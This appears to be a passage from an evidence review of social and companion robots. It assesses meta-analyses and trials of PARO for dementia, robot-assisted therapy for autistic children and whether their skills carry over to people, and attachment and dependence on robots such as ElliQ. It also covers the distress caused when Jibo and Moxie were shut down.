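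Yu and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they describe some of these results as evidence that PARO has no effect. Their interval for agitation is compatible with a moderate benefit as well as with none. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (2021) and *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached similar estimates but concluded that robots reduce agitation. In this table, positive numbers again favour the robot.

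| Review | Trials | Effect on agitation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* | 3 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.57 |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| Kim and Jeon | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |

*Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* (Noh and Shim, 2023) also found less agitation, and *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* lists another review with an estimate of 0.38. The reviews pooled many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, at least three of the four reviews in the table used the Norwegian PARO trial by Jøranson's team.

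The main disagreement is about how certain the estimate is. Kim and Jeon used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which allows for the difficulty of estimating the variation between a few trials. Many reviewers multiply the standard error by 1.96 however few trials they have, but with the correction the multiplier for four trials is 3.182. If Kim and Jeon had used 1.96 with the same standard error, their interval for agitation would have been 0.08 to 0.56, and they would have reported a significant benefit. Their first submission used a less cautious method, and they switched to this one in revision.

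Some reviews also treat cluster trials as if researchers had randomised each resident separately. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes a result for 139 people at 15 weeks that almost certainly comes from the Australian trial, which randomised whole nursing homes. The review's confidence interval for that result (0.13 to 0.80 in PARO's favour) is as narrow as if the 139 people had been randomised individually. In the trial's own analysis, the interval at 15 weeks included zero. Yu and colleagues instead reduced each cluster trial to its effective sample size and left out the Australian trial's agitation scores because too many were missing.

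Fan and colleagues also found a reduction in anxiety, of 1.93 points, but it came from only two trials with 102 people. One was Petersen's, with its ambiguous table. The two changes in that table differ by 1.95 points, so if that difference is read as an improvement, the pooled result is almost the same as Petersen's alone. Yu and colleagues pooled the same two trials and found no clear effect (0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.85 to 1.33). They also found strong disagreement between the trials' results, whereas Fan and colleagues found none.

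### Trials counted more than once

*Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (Nam and Park, 2024) is the most favourable of these reviews. It pooled 20 trials and found an average effect of 0.286 after treatment and 0.279 at later follow-up. Both effects are small, and 0.286 is lower than Kim and Jeon's estimate for neuropsychiatric symptoms. But Nam and Park treat the effects as well established and argue that lasting benefits could help offset the robots' cost.

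Several of the 20 pooled trials are reports about the same people. Three appear to describe the Australian trial, with samples of 278, 275 and 122. These add up to 675 people, but the trial enrolled only 415. The analysis also counts a Hong Kong trial and the Norwegian trial twice each. Counting two reports on the same residents as independent evidence makes the average look more certain than it is and gives that trial too much influence. The evidence for lasting benefits has the same problem, because its seven results come from only five groups of people.

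Nam and Park analyzed different outcomes separately and treated 174 results as independent, although many came from the same trial. The 84 results for social participation produced a very narrow confidence interval (0.231 to 0.342). They also agreed with each other more closely than independent results usually would, as we would expect of results from the same residents.

Kim and Jeon counted each group of participants only once in each average. They identified 11 reports that came from four groups of people, so their 34 reports describe at most 27 separate trials. Only four reports had more than 200 participants, and three of those were about the Australian trial.

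Small trials are also a problem because those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Fan and colleagues found signs of this in the trials of agitation, but correcting for it barely changed their estimate. Nam and Park ruled it out, partly because it would take 952 missing studies to overturn their result. That number depends on the combined significance of the published results, so counting trials twice inflates it. Kim and Jeon did not run a formal test because they never had the ten trials required for an informative one.

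### Participants and staff who know about the robot

Kim and Jeon rated none of their 34 reports as having a low overall risk of bias, partly because nobody can hide a robot from participants and staff. They rated four as high risk and had some concerns about the other 30. Fan and colleagues likewise judged only one trial to have a low risk of bias from participants and staff knowing about the treatment. But Nam and Park rated all 20 of theirs as low risk for departures from the planned treatment, the category in which Kim and Jeon found the most problems. The reviews covered many of the same trials, so the reviewers must have judged them differently.

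The results for neuropsychiatric symptoms are consistent with the suspicion that unblinded ratings exaggerate benefits. The largest effect (1.05) came from the Joy for All trial, in which care staff who knew about the pets scored the symptoms. Valentí Soler's team used blinded raters, and leaving out their trial raises the average effect from 0.44 to 0.54. Two trials can't establish a pattern, especially since the robots and control groups also differed.

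For future trials, Kim and Jeon recommend blinded assessors and active controls, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### The facilitator and the setting

Kim and Jeon suggest that robots work best as part of a structured routine with a trained facilitator. For people with moderate to severe dementia, the arrangement they consider most promising is PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week for at least ten weeks. Ten weeks of sessions could take up to 15 hours of a staff member's time for each resident or group, which a home should include in the cost.

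The suggestion is plausible but poorly tested. In trials that compare facilitated sessions with usual care, any benefit could come from the facilitator. The pooled trials don't consistently favour facilitated sessions either. In the Joy for All trial, which had the largest effect, staff used the pets as they liked. Yu and colleagues separate sessions in which someone encouraged the interaction from those in which residents used PARO as they wished. Among the better trials they pooled, neither kind had an immediate effect on agitation, although agitation was lower in Jøranson's facilitated groups three months later. To find out what the facilitator adds, researchers would have to give everyone the same robot and randomise who gets a facilitator.

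Yu and colleagues describe a small Dutch trial in which residents with dementia met a facilitator who brought a robotic cat, a real dog or no animal. Residents interacted more with the facilitator when the robot was there, so it may have given them something to talk about. But they interacted less with the robot in later sessions, and only four of the 16 people in the robot group completed all eight sessions.

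The evidence for longer programmes is also weak. Fan and colleagues conclude that robots may work better the longer a programme lasts, but Nam and Park found no significant relationship between duration and benefit. The Australian trial lasted ten weeks without a clear improvement on the staff's agitation questionnaire.

There is even less evidence about private homes. Effects were smaller and less consistent in the two reports in Kim and Jeon's review from homes or other community settings. Kim and Jeon had not planned to compare settings, and two reports are too few for a firm conclusion. The review's seven outcomes also do not include loneliness, the main reason for giving a companion robot to someone who lives alone.

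*A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) tested PARO with 30 people who had dementia and lived in the community. Participants had six weeks of group sessions at a day centre, then their family carers gave them PARO at home for six weeks. According to Yu and colleagues, only 53% spent at least ten minutes a day with it at home, and it had no clear effect on agitation, depression or cognition. The trial was too small to show that PARO doesn't work at home, but it suggests that people use it less without scheduled sessions.

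### Limits of Kim and Jeon's review

Kim and Jeon did not publicly preregister their review. They wrote a protocol before the search and offer it on request, but readers cannot easily check which decisions came later. About a quarter of the pooled results came from text or graphs instead of published tables, and leaving these out substantially reduced the estimate for stress and pain.

The meta-analysis also describes no correction for cluster trials. Its confidence interval for the Joy for All trial (0.52 to 1.59) is as narrow as if the 63 surviving residents had been randomised individually. A correction would have widened that interval and given the trial less weight in the average. Because the trial had the largest effect, the corrected average would probably be somewhat lower than 0.44.

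The review's text also contains errors. It attributes a difference in agitation of −1.89 points (95% confidence interval −5.81 to 2.02) to a trial of a humanoid robot by Chen's team in Hong Kong. That is the Australian trial's result for PARO against usual care, and elsewhere the review correctly attributes it to Moyle's team. The review also gives two different lists of the four reports with a high risk of bias. It is unclear whether either error affected the averages, but the original papers are a safer source for the result of any single trial.

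Finally, the pooled averages omit some relevant trials. The averages for agitation include neither Liang's trial nor Pu's trial of PARO for people with dementia and chronic pain, although Yu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used both. Neither trial found a clear effect on agitation, so including them might have lowered the estimate. Kim and Jeon searched up to April 2026, but the latest trial they included dates from 2024, so they omit the DREAM trials of robot therapy for autistic children, published in December 2025. The DREAM clinic trial alone had 69 children, nearly half as many as the five trials they pooled for social and communication skills combined.

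## Whether skills learned with a robot carry over to people

The five trials in Kim and Jeon's average for social and communication skills measured five different things. Two used general ratings of autistic behaviour, and the others counted joint attention, gestures or eye contact. Their average can't show whether the children got on better with people in daily life, which is what most families want from therapy.

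### Four kinds of improvement

Suppose a boy practises joint attention with the robot NAO in a clinic. After a few weeks, he may be better at following the robot's gaze. He may also follow the gaze of his therapist and his teacher at school, and still do so a month after the robot has gone. Only gains that appear without the robot, especially with other people, count as transfer.

A study can find improvement only in interactions with the robot. The Star reports that children in DREAM's trial, held in schools and therapy centres, imitated better when facing a robot than when facing a human. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a guardian whose son correctly answered a robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

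Skills learned with a robot may fail to carry over to people partly because robots are predictable, which is also what makes them appealing. A robot can show sadness in the same simple way every time, whereas a crying sister may also be shouting, hiding her face or blaming her brother. Practising only with the robot doesn't teach a child to cope with that variety.

### The novelty effect

People pay attention to a new object partly because it is new, and this effect fades as they get used to it. In a study with a single laboratory session, the robot is new throughout, so nobody can tell how much of a child's interest would last into a second week. Comparing the robot with a human partner doesn't solve the problem, because the child has met many people but perhaps never a robot. Researchers have to continue the sessions until interest levels off, or recruit children who already know the robot.

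Longer studies have found that interest can fall or rise. *The use of social robots with children and young people*, a systematic review, lists a home study of two boys whose attention to a humanoid robot was declining at six weeks. *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use* (Pakkar, Clabaugh and colleagues, 2020) describes lending an owl-like robot called Kiwi to eight autistic children for a month each. The researchers concluded from interviews that its appeal outlasted the novelty, although one girl was growing tired of it by the end. Another girl needed persuading to play for two weeks, then began asking for Kiwi as soon as she woke up, a change that a one-week study would have missed.

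Parents of two of the children also said that their children talked more to schoolmates, and one of these children particularly wanted to talk about the robot, Kiwi. This would be transfer to other people in another setting, but the evidence is only the parents' impressions, and an exciting new pet might have given the children just as much to talk about.

A child can keep learning even as their interest fades. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* describes a study in which children's joint attention improved while they gradually paid less attention to the NAO robot.

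### The Yale home study

Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, tested autistic children with a person, without the robot. They put an early version of the tabletop robot Jibo in the homes of 12 children aged 6 to 12 for 30 days. Each day the robot, running without an operator, led the child and a caregiver through up to 30 minutes of stories and touchscreen games, and adjusted the games' difficulty to the child's results. In one game, the child built a rocket on the screen and then had to tell the caregiver how to build the same one. The robot also looked from the child to the screen and then to the caregiver, to encourage the child to look at the caregiver too.

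The children averaged 23 sessions, or nearly 11 hours in total. Sessions averaged 27 minutes at the start of the month and 25 minutes at the end, and caregivers did not find it harder to engage the children as time went on.

The robot seems to have lost some of its appeal, however. In *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025) used software to analyse recordings of the sessions. Over the weeks, the children's looks at the robot became shorter and their looks at the screen became longer, so the games may have held their interest better than Jibo did. By the last week the children looked at their caregivers more often, but this was during sessions, with the robot present. Several changes appeared only after two weeks, so Ramnauth's team recommends running similar programmes for longer than that before judging them.

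To test transfer, a researcher played with each child away from the robot and worked six prompts into the play. These tested, for example, whether the child followed the researcher's gaze or noticed what the researcher was interested in. The researchers gave the test four times. The table shows average scores for nine children, leaving out two with missing data and one outside the test's age range.

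| When | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 | 4.46 |
| First day with the robot | 15.67 | 3.81 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 | 3.79 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.22 | 5.02 |

Scores rose 5.22 points while the robot was in the home, from 15.67 on the first day to 20.89 (p = 0.001). A month later they were 18.22, still 2.55 points above the first-day score, so 49% of the gain remained. That figure depends heavily on the low first-day score. Measured from the test a month before the first day, the gain was 4.00 points, and only 1.33 points (33%) remained.

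The final score did not differ significantly from the first-day score (p = 0.083), but this does not show that the gain had disappeared. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 5.5 points for the remaining gain, which includes both zero and the full 5.22 points. By the same calculation, the fall of 2.67 points after the robot left was also not significant (p is about 0.07). With nine children and no control group, the study does not establish whether the gain lasted.

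The rise during the month is stronger evidence, because the children showed it with a person while the robot was absent. But the games that month also required them to talk and listen to a caregiver, so they may have carried the skill over from one adult to another, with the robot only running the games. Half an hour of structured play with a parent every day might help without any robot. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the robot's contribution from that of the games.

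Caregivers reported that the children made more eye contact and conversation, with them and with other people. On a five-point scale, for example, their ratings of how often the child tried to start communicating with others rose from 3.00 to 3.91. All 12 caregivers gave a rating of exactly 3 on the first day, which suggests they treated the middle of the scale as a starting point. Their later ratings may therefore show how much they thought the child had changed, and they knew the child had spent a month in a programme meant to produce such changes.

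### What a withdrawal design can show

The Yale study used a baseline, treatment and withdrawal design, in which researchers measure each child before, during and after the treatment. Each child serves as their own comparison, which is useful when children differ as much as these did in their abilities and other therapies. If scores stay level before the treatment, rise during it and fall after it stops, ordinary development is an unlikely explanation, because it would not reverse when the robot was removed.

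A withdrawal design, like a crossover trial, is awkward for teaching because a child is supposed to keep the skill. If the Yale children had kept their whole gain, the study would have provided weaker evidence that the programme caused it. Their lower score at the end supports the claim that the programme worked, but makes it less likely that the effects last. Scassellati and colleagues accept both points and suggest that the gain may fade without continued support.

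Studies of this kind usually measure children several times in each phase. The Yale team tested them only at the start and end of each phase, so a few children's good or bad days could look like a change.

Repeated testing could also have raised the scores. By the third test, the children had already seen the same six prompts twice and may have felt more at ease with the researchers. Practice alone does not explain the results well, since scores fell slightly between the first two tests and again between the last two. But it could explain part of the rise and part of the gain that remained at the last test. Testing other autistic children on the same four dates without giving them the robot would have shown how much practice contributed. Scassellati and colleagues call their study an open-label pilot, meaning that everyone knew who was receiving the treatment, and ask for randomised trials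 that better control for practice effects.

### The Dutch trial

Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues ran a randomised trial of pivotal response treatment, a play-based therapy that builds on what the child already wants. They followed the children for three months after therapy ended. If a girl reaches for a toy car, the therapist waits for her to ask for it or prompts her to, then gives her the car as the reward. Parents learn to do the same at home.

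The 73 children were aged 3 to 8. One group had 20 weekly sessions of the therapy, another had the same therapy with the NAO robot, and the third had the clinic's usual treatment, such as family therapy or social skills groups. A therapist controlled the robot, which took part only in the first 15 minutes of each of the 14 sessions that parents and children attended together, or three and a half hours in total.

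At the end of treatment, the groups did not differ significantly in parents' or teachers' average ratings of social skills. Three months later, parents' ratings had improved more in the robot group than in the group given the same therapy without a robot (d = 0.88) or the group given usual treatment (d = 0.87). Teachers' ratings still did not differ. The table gives the percentage of children in each group who improved by the trial's own criteria.

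| Judged by | When | Therapy with robot | Therapy without robot | Usual treatment | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | End | 28 | 13 | 18 | 0.42 |
| Parents | Three months later | 50 | 12 | 20 | 0.008 |
| Teachers | End | 43 | 13 | 18 | 0.050 |
| Teachers | Three months later | 37 | 17 | 22 | 0.29 |
| Psychiatrists (general functioning) | End | 67 | 44 | 36 | 0.10 |
| Psychiatrists (general functioning) | Three months later | 71 | 48 | 45 | 0.16 |
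| Clinicians (signs of autism on the ADOS) | End | 64 | 14 | 22 | 0.009 |

Parents knew whether their child had worked with the robot, so their ratings alone would be weak evidence. But the robot group did better in every row, including those from people who did not know the child's group. The ADOS result is the best evidence of transfer in the trial because a blinded clinician observed the child directly. However, the researchers counted moves between three broad severity bands, so a one-point change could count as an improvement. Ramnauth's team, writing about the Yale data, also points out that the ADOS is a diagnostic tool and is not sensitive to short-term change.

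The psychiatrists relied on reports from each child's coordinating therapist and never examined the children themselves. The therapists knew which group each child was in, and although they were told not to reveal it, this knowledge may have influenced their reports. The researchers also counted how often children in the two therapy groups started communicating with a therapist unprompted, and found no significant difference. Kim and Jeon cite a separate report by de Korte, one of the trial's authors, in which the robot group had an advantage in some kinds of self-initiated communication.

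One therapist, who was also an author of the paper, operated the robot in every session, so the advantage could have come from that therapist's skill or enthusiasm. To separate the robot's effect from the therapist's, the researchers would have needed several therapists, each treating some children with the robot and others without it.

### Comparing the Yale and Dutch results

Joint attention fell after the robot left in the Yale study, whereas Dutch parents saw the clearest advantage three months after the last session. The Dutch parents may have kept using techniques they had learned, while the Yale families lost the games along with the robot. But in recordings from the final sessions, parents in the Dutch robot group used the techniques correctly 20% of the time, compared with 36% for parents whose children had the therapy without a robot. Parents in the robot group had spent part of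 each session watching NAO instead of practising.

Time with the robot doesn't explain the difference either, since the Yale children had about three times as much. But the Dutch programme lasted 20 weeks rather than 30 days, which may have given families more time to form new habits.

The results may not conflict. The Yale study measured a specific skill in nine children, and its confidence interval is consistent with their having kept the whole gain. The Dutch parents rated general social behaviour over several months of ordinary life. On the blinded measures, the Dutch robot group was already ahead at the end of treatment and did not clearly increase its lead later. Together, the studies make some transfer to people plausible, but they don't establish how much the robot adds or how long the benefit lasts.

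### Removing the robot from half the homes

Meng and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test the effects of taking a robot away. They recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had been using Qrobot for up to three months. Qrobot is a talking desktop penguin, sold to consumers, that plays stories and quizzes. Half the children kept it for another eight weeks, and the other half's families put it out of reach. The families did not follow any therapy programme.

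At the end, guardians rated anxiety lower among children who had kept the robot, Qrobot (d = 0.92). The children without it did better on measures concerning other people. Guardians' ratings of social motivation rose from 32.8 to 41.2 for children without the robot and fell from 35.1 to 30.2 for those who kept it. On a test of judging feelings from pictures of eyes, average scores rose from 13.8 to 16.6 out of 28 without the robot and fell from 13.8 to 13.3 with it.

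The trial gives reason not to treat enjoyment as a sign of social progress, because the children who kept Qrobot gave it almost perfect scores for ease of use. But it doesn't show that the robot held them back. Of the 18 families who gave up the robot and completed the trial, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and these may have produced the gains. Guardians also knew whether the robot was there, which could have biased their ratings. A rise of more than one standard deviation in social motivation is surprisingly large for eight weeks without a desktop toy, which makes such bias more likely. The picture test is less open to this bias, but it measures judgements about photographs rather than how a child treats people.

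The trial also did not establish that Qrobot had taught the children anything. To find out whether skills last without the robot, researchers would have to measure what children learned with it, then remove it and test the same skills with people.

Meng and colleagues suggest ending every robot activity by sending the child to a person, for instance to ask a parent how they feel. Jibo's glances at the caregiver in the Yale study had a similar purpose. The idea is sensible, but testing it would require a trial that compares the same robot with and without this feature.

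### Other recent trials

Few other trials from 2025 and 2026 test transfer well. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted…*, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) gave 65 children with autism or Down syndrome either five sessions with a live dog, five sessions with a robot dog, or no treatment, and had their parents fill in questionnaires. The 2026 review *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* reports that the live dog led to greater gains in emotional attunement and regulation than the robot or no treatment, although some children responded strongly to the robot.

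The Cozmo pilot by Ghiglino and colleagues used a standard test of theory of mind, which is better evidence of transfer than success in the robot's own exercises, but doing well on the test does not show that someone can understand a friend. In Chung's trial, the robot group improved more than the group with a human therapist, but Hedrih notes that the trial did not assess whether the gains lasted.

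*Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* (Benedicto-Rodríguez, Bellon-Berna and Ferrández, 2025) describes a study of a therapy similar to the Dutch one, with the humanoid robot Pepper. The 25 children were not randomised, and the researchers considered their preferences when forming the groups. Before and after each session, the children chose a face to show how they felt, which measures their mood around the robot. Parents also answered a weekly questionnaire about social communication, but it covers the past three months and the programme lasted only about six weeks, so many of the answers would have included time before the therapy began.

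Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati tested a home robot with autistic adults in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, and the participants got better at starting conversations. The study lasted only a week, while Ramnauth's analysis of the Yale data suggests that the novelty takes two weeks to fade.

There is also some direct evidence about chatbots. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which college students talked with an AI agent about either high-quality social interactions or breathing exercises. The social interaction group reported more contact with people the next day and responded faster in a conversation with a stranger two days later. The breathing group is a good active control, but most of the students already had the ability they were practising, and two days is a short follow-up. The expectation that a chatbot could have the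 same effect for autistic children or people with dementia is based on analogy.

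## Attachment, dependence and the removal of the robot

A therapy robot is meant to be used only until the child no longer needs it, but a companion robot has no such end point, and its owner may come to rely on it for years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a widower who has lived with the tabletop robot ElliQ for about four years. Critics worry that such owners will become dependent, but neither frequent use nor affection shows that they have.

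| | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | The person uses the robot often | Records of how often and for how long |
| Attachment | The person has a strong emotional tie to this robot | Seeking it out when upset, preferring it to an identical robot, distress when it is gone |
| Dependence | Reliance leaves the person worse off without the robot, or displaces human contact or skills | Worse mood, functioning or skills after removal than in similar people who never had a robot, or less human contact while using it |
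| Replacement of human contact | People spend less time with the user because of the robot | Fewer visits, calls or minutes of staff time than in a comparison group |

Removing a robot can end its benefit without harming the user. Suppose a man scores 45 on a loneliness scale before he gets a robot, 41 while he has it and 45 again after it goes. He has lost something useful, but he is no lonelier than before he got it. If his score rises to 50 and stays there, he may have become dependent, or a friend may have died in the meantime. To tell the difference, researchers need to follow similar people who never had a robot.

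Users can also lose human contact without relying on the robot. A care home may cancel a resident's afternoon visitor because it has bought a robotic seal, even if she ignores the seal.

Most researchers use "attachment" to mean strong affection. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, use a stricter definition taken from research on infants and parents. To count as attached, a person must turn to one particular robot for comfort under stress and explore more confidently when it is available. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier reviewers that no known relationship with a robot has met this standard.

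Khan and Blagrove suggest testing whether someone cares about one particular robot by offering the owner a choice between it and an identical robot with the same memories. Some owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs made a similar choice after Sony stopped supporting them in 2014, when they paid outside repairers to keep their own dog running instead of switching to a newer model. Short studies can reveal little about such attachments. Of 30 studies in a review that Khan and Blagrove cite, 16 lasted less than a day and only five lasted two months or more.

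### Whether robots replace human company

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to reduce staff. Even a cleaning robot could deprive a resident of her daily chat with the cleaner. Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised the same concern in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), and added that relatives might visit less if they thought a robot was keeping someone company. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has warned since *Alone Together* (2011) that people may come to prefer companions that make no demands, and lose practice at dealing with each other. According to MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*, her latest book discusses the risks of AI companionship for school-aged children. In Rosalsky's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a child-development expert makes a similar point about AI toys.

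The opposing view is that robots give people something to talk about and encourage others to spend time with them. The Sharkeys accepted that this could also happen. A robotic cat may start a conversation between two residents who have run out of things to say, or give a grandchild a reason to visit.

Trials can test only part of this dispute. Researchers usually add a robot to existing care for a few weeks, so they cannot see whether a manager would cut staff hours two years later. The Sparrows' main prediction therefore remains untested.

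The best data on human contact come from Murayama and Takase's trial in Japanese homes, where a talking robot made no clear difference to how often people met or phoned friends and relatives. The large Australian trial of the PARO seal could not test the effect on human contact well, because residents had their sessions alone.

The evidence that robots bring people together comes mainly from places where other people are already nearby. Khan and Blagrove describe a study by Wada and Shibata in which care house residents interacted more with each other in the month after two robotic seals arrived. Measures of stress hormones in the residents' urine also improved. But the study had no comparison group, so another novelty might have had the same effect.

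*To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes how Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the Washington coast, told the women in her yoga class about her robot, ElliQ, and invited them to meet it. She had known them for a decade, and they had recently begun staying after class to talk, so the robot gave her something to talk about but did not create the friendships.

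The trials with autistic children show some signs of displacement. In the Dutch trial, parents spent part of each session watching the NAO robot instead of practising the therapy techniques themselves. In Meng's trial, many families who put the Qrobot penguin away described more shared activities. These may have filled time that the robot used to occupy, but the parents knew they were in a study about removing it.

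### How few trials looked for dependence

None of the main trials in dementia care, autism therapy or companionship appears to have measured dependence directly. Kim and Jeon pooled seven outcomes from randomised trials, and dependence was not among them. Satake's review of talking devices for older people found no study that measured social isolation with a validated scale, so those studies could easily have missed a loss of human contact.

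A few studies provide indirect evidence because they tested people again after the robot had gone. In the Yale home study, the children's joint attention fell after the robot left, but not below its level before the robot arrived. Five weeks after the Australian trial's last session, residents who had used PARO were not clearly worse off than those in usual care. Pleasure had fallen more among residents who had used a switched-off PARO. This may be a chance result, but people might also miss a robot that served only as a soft toy.

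These findings are mildly reassuring, but the Australian residents had the seal for only 45 minutes a week. Someone who has talked to a robot every day for four years may react very differently. Baycrest's unpublished trial of ElliQ, which planned to test owners again after they returned the robot, could have helped to show whether this is true.

Researchers have rarely measured distress when they take a robot away permanently. Meng's trial comes closest, since guardians rated the children who had lost Qrobot as more anxious at the end than those who had kept it. Losing the robot may have made children anxious, or having it may have kept the others calm. The guardians' expectations could also have affected the ratings.

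Even if researchers test 30 participants for dependence and find no cases, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Average scores can also hide serious harm to one or two people. Khan and Blagrove recommend that researchers record "not tested" separately from "not met" when they classify a relationship. The same rule would be useful for dependence, and researchers would have to record "not tested" for nearly every robot trial.

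### How ElliQ's designers tried to prevent overdependence

In the preprint *Building a companion* (1 August 2026), Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues examine how the company behind ElliQ thought about this problem. They analysed the company's public code of ethics, an article by its chief executive, Dor Skuler, and an unpublished guide to the robot's character. A principle called "Human Connection First" requires ElliQ to create opportunities for its owner to talk to other people, for example by suggesting a call to a relative. It also requires a daily limit on how often ElliQ starts an interaction. Another principle forbids the company from exploiting the owner's relationship with ElliQ to sell them more products.

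The preprint analyses documents and does not study users, so it shows what the designers intended but not whether their rules prevent dependence. Skuler and another company employee, two of its seven authors, worked on those documents. The limit applies only to approaches by the robot, so a user can still talk to ElliQ all day. Berlinger and colleagues do not report how many approaches the limit allows.

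Berlinger and colleagues interpret the principle as rejecting metrics that rank time with a robot above time with people. Skuler still presents heavy use as a sign of success. According to Saslow, he told investors that people interacted with ElliQ an average of 41 times a day. Skuler also said that the company had analysed more than 100 users' relationships with the robot, and that most confided in it as a close friend, therapist or life partner. Some of the 41 interactions may be brief reminders, and people can confide in a robot without depending on it. The company could test its principle by randomly giving some owners a version without the prompts to contact people, then comparing both groups' calls and visits.

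### When a trial ends

Researchers know in advance when a trial will end, so they can tell a family the date before anyone agrees to take part, remind the child as the date approaches, and check on the child afterwards. These steps matter most in home studies, where a child may grow fond of the robot over several weeks, as one girl did with the owl-like robot Kiwi.

The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, requires researchers and sponsors to plan for participants who still need a treatment that a trial has found beneficial. Few robots have such a clear benefit, but researchers who encourage a child to befriend a robot create a risk that the child will be distressed to lose it. They should therefore plan for the robot's removal whether or not it helps the child.

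One solution is to let people keep the robot. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 19 families who had been given a reading robot. Four years later, 18 still had it, although the children had outgrown it, and families kept it charged and on display. The study shows that a child can outgrow a robot without a sudden goodbye, but it cannot show how the children would have reacted to losing the robots, because nobody took them away.

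### When the company closes

Many home robots depend on a company's servers and stop working when the company can no longer pay for them. In March 2019, about 18 months after its release, the tabletop robot Jibo played its owners a farewell message and danced. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) quotes the message, which told owners that the servers would be turned off "soon". *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that nobody had named a date. It also quotes a letter to Jibo from an owner's eight-year-old granddaughter, which ends "I will always love you. Thank you for being my friend."

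The closure of Embodied, the maker of Moxie, affected children more directly. Moxie is a small robot with which children aged five to ten practise skills such as taking turns and managing emotions. In *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie*, Hurst, Clabaugh and colleagues report improvements in the company's own preliminary study of 12 children. They also describe the robot's backstory, in which a fictional Global Robotics Laboratory has sent Moxie to learn how to be a good friend, with the child as its mentor. That story may make practice more enjoyable, but it also gives a child reason to feel responsible for what happens to the robot.

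In December 2024, Embodied told families in its *Closing FAQs* that an investor had withdrawn and that Moxie would probably stop working within days. There would be no support staff, repairs or general refunds, although recent buyers might get their money back if someone bought the company. Families who had borrowed to buy the robot would have to deal with the lender. Embodied supplied a letter from the fictional laboratory to help parents explain the closure, and noted that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice.

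News coverage matches the company's account of why the robots would stop working. Longreads (2026), introducing a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that Embodied could no longer pay for the servers and quotes a parent who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated". DeGeurin (2024) writes in *I love you… goodbye* that parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees and that some reportedly suggested buying the company.

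The distress was real, but nobody knows how common it was. Yang and colleagues searched social media and found only 11 distinct videos about the shutdown, though the company had reached tens of thousands of American families. They chose four that showed distressed children. Parents whose children weren't upset were less likely to post a video, as were parents who thought their child's grief was private.

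Embodied first told families that Moxie could not run without the company's cloud servers, but former members of its technical team then built OpenMoxie, which lets owners run a server on their own computer. Robots Around the House's *Moxie Christmas Miracle* gives the planned release date as 17 January 2025. Embodied told owners in a letter, *OpenMoxie Release*, to update their robots before the company's servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. A child who said goodbye in early December might therefore have had the robot for another seven weeks.

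According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie restored features such as reading and daily missions. But owners who missed the update could not use it, and Embodied did not help those who had trouble installing it. Yang and colleagues call the project damage control. That seems harsh, since the project gave some families a working robot after the money had run out, but they are right that it required technical skills many parents lack. There appears to be no published count of how many robots still work.

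*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examines Embodied's announcements and users' online reactions. It concludes that the company left parents to handle both the technical work and the children's feelings, and recommends that companies design the end of a robot's service as carefully as its introduction.

Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults four minutes of their videos of upset children and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and government. Many wanted robots that could keep working offline, but they disagreed about whether a service should have to continue after a company closes. Watching the videos just beforehand probably affected their answers, and the survey can't show what would have helped the children.

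Some precautions are sensible even without a trial. A company can build basic offline functions before it sells the first robot, set aside enough money to run the servers for a notice period, and arrange to release its software. It should also give families a firm shutdown date. These measures cost money that a failing company will not have, so buyers and public agencies should ask for them before paying for the robots.

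### Subscriptions, software updates and death

Users can also lose a robot while its maker is still in business. According to Saslow, an ElliQ subscription costs about $700 a year, and a regional nonprofit pays for Worrell's as part of a pilot programme. If the programme ends and nobody else pays, she could lose the robot as Moxie's owners did. Before funding runs out, agencies that hand out robots should therefore decide what will happen to the robots.

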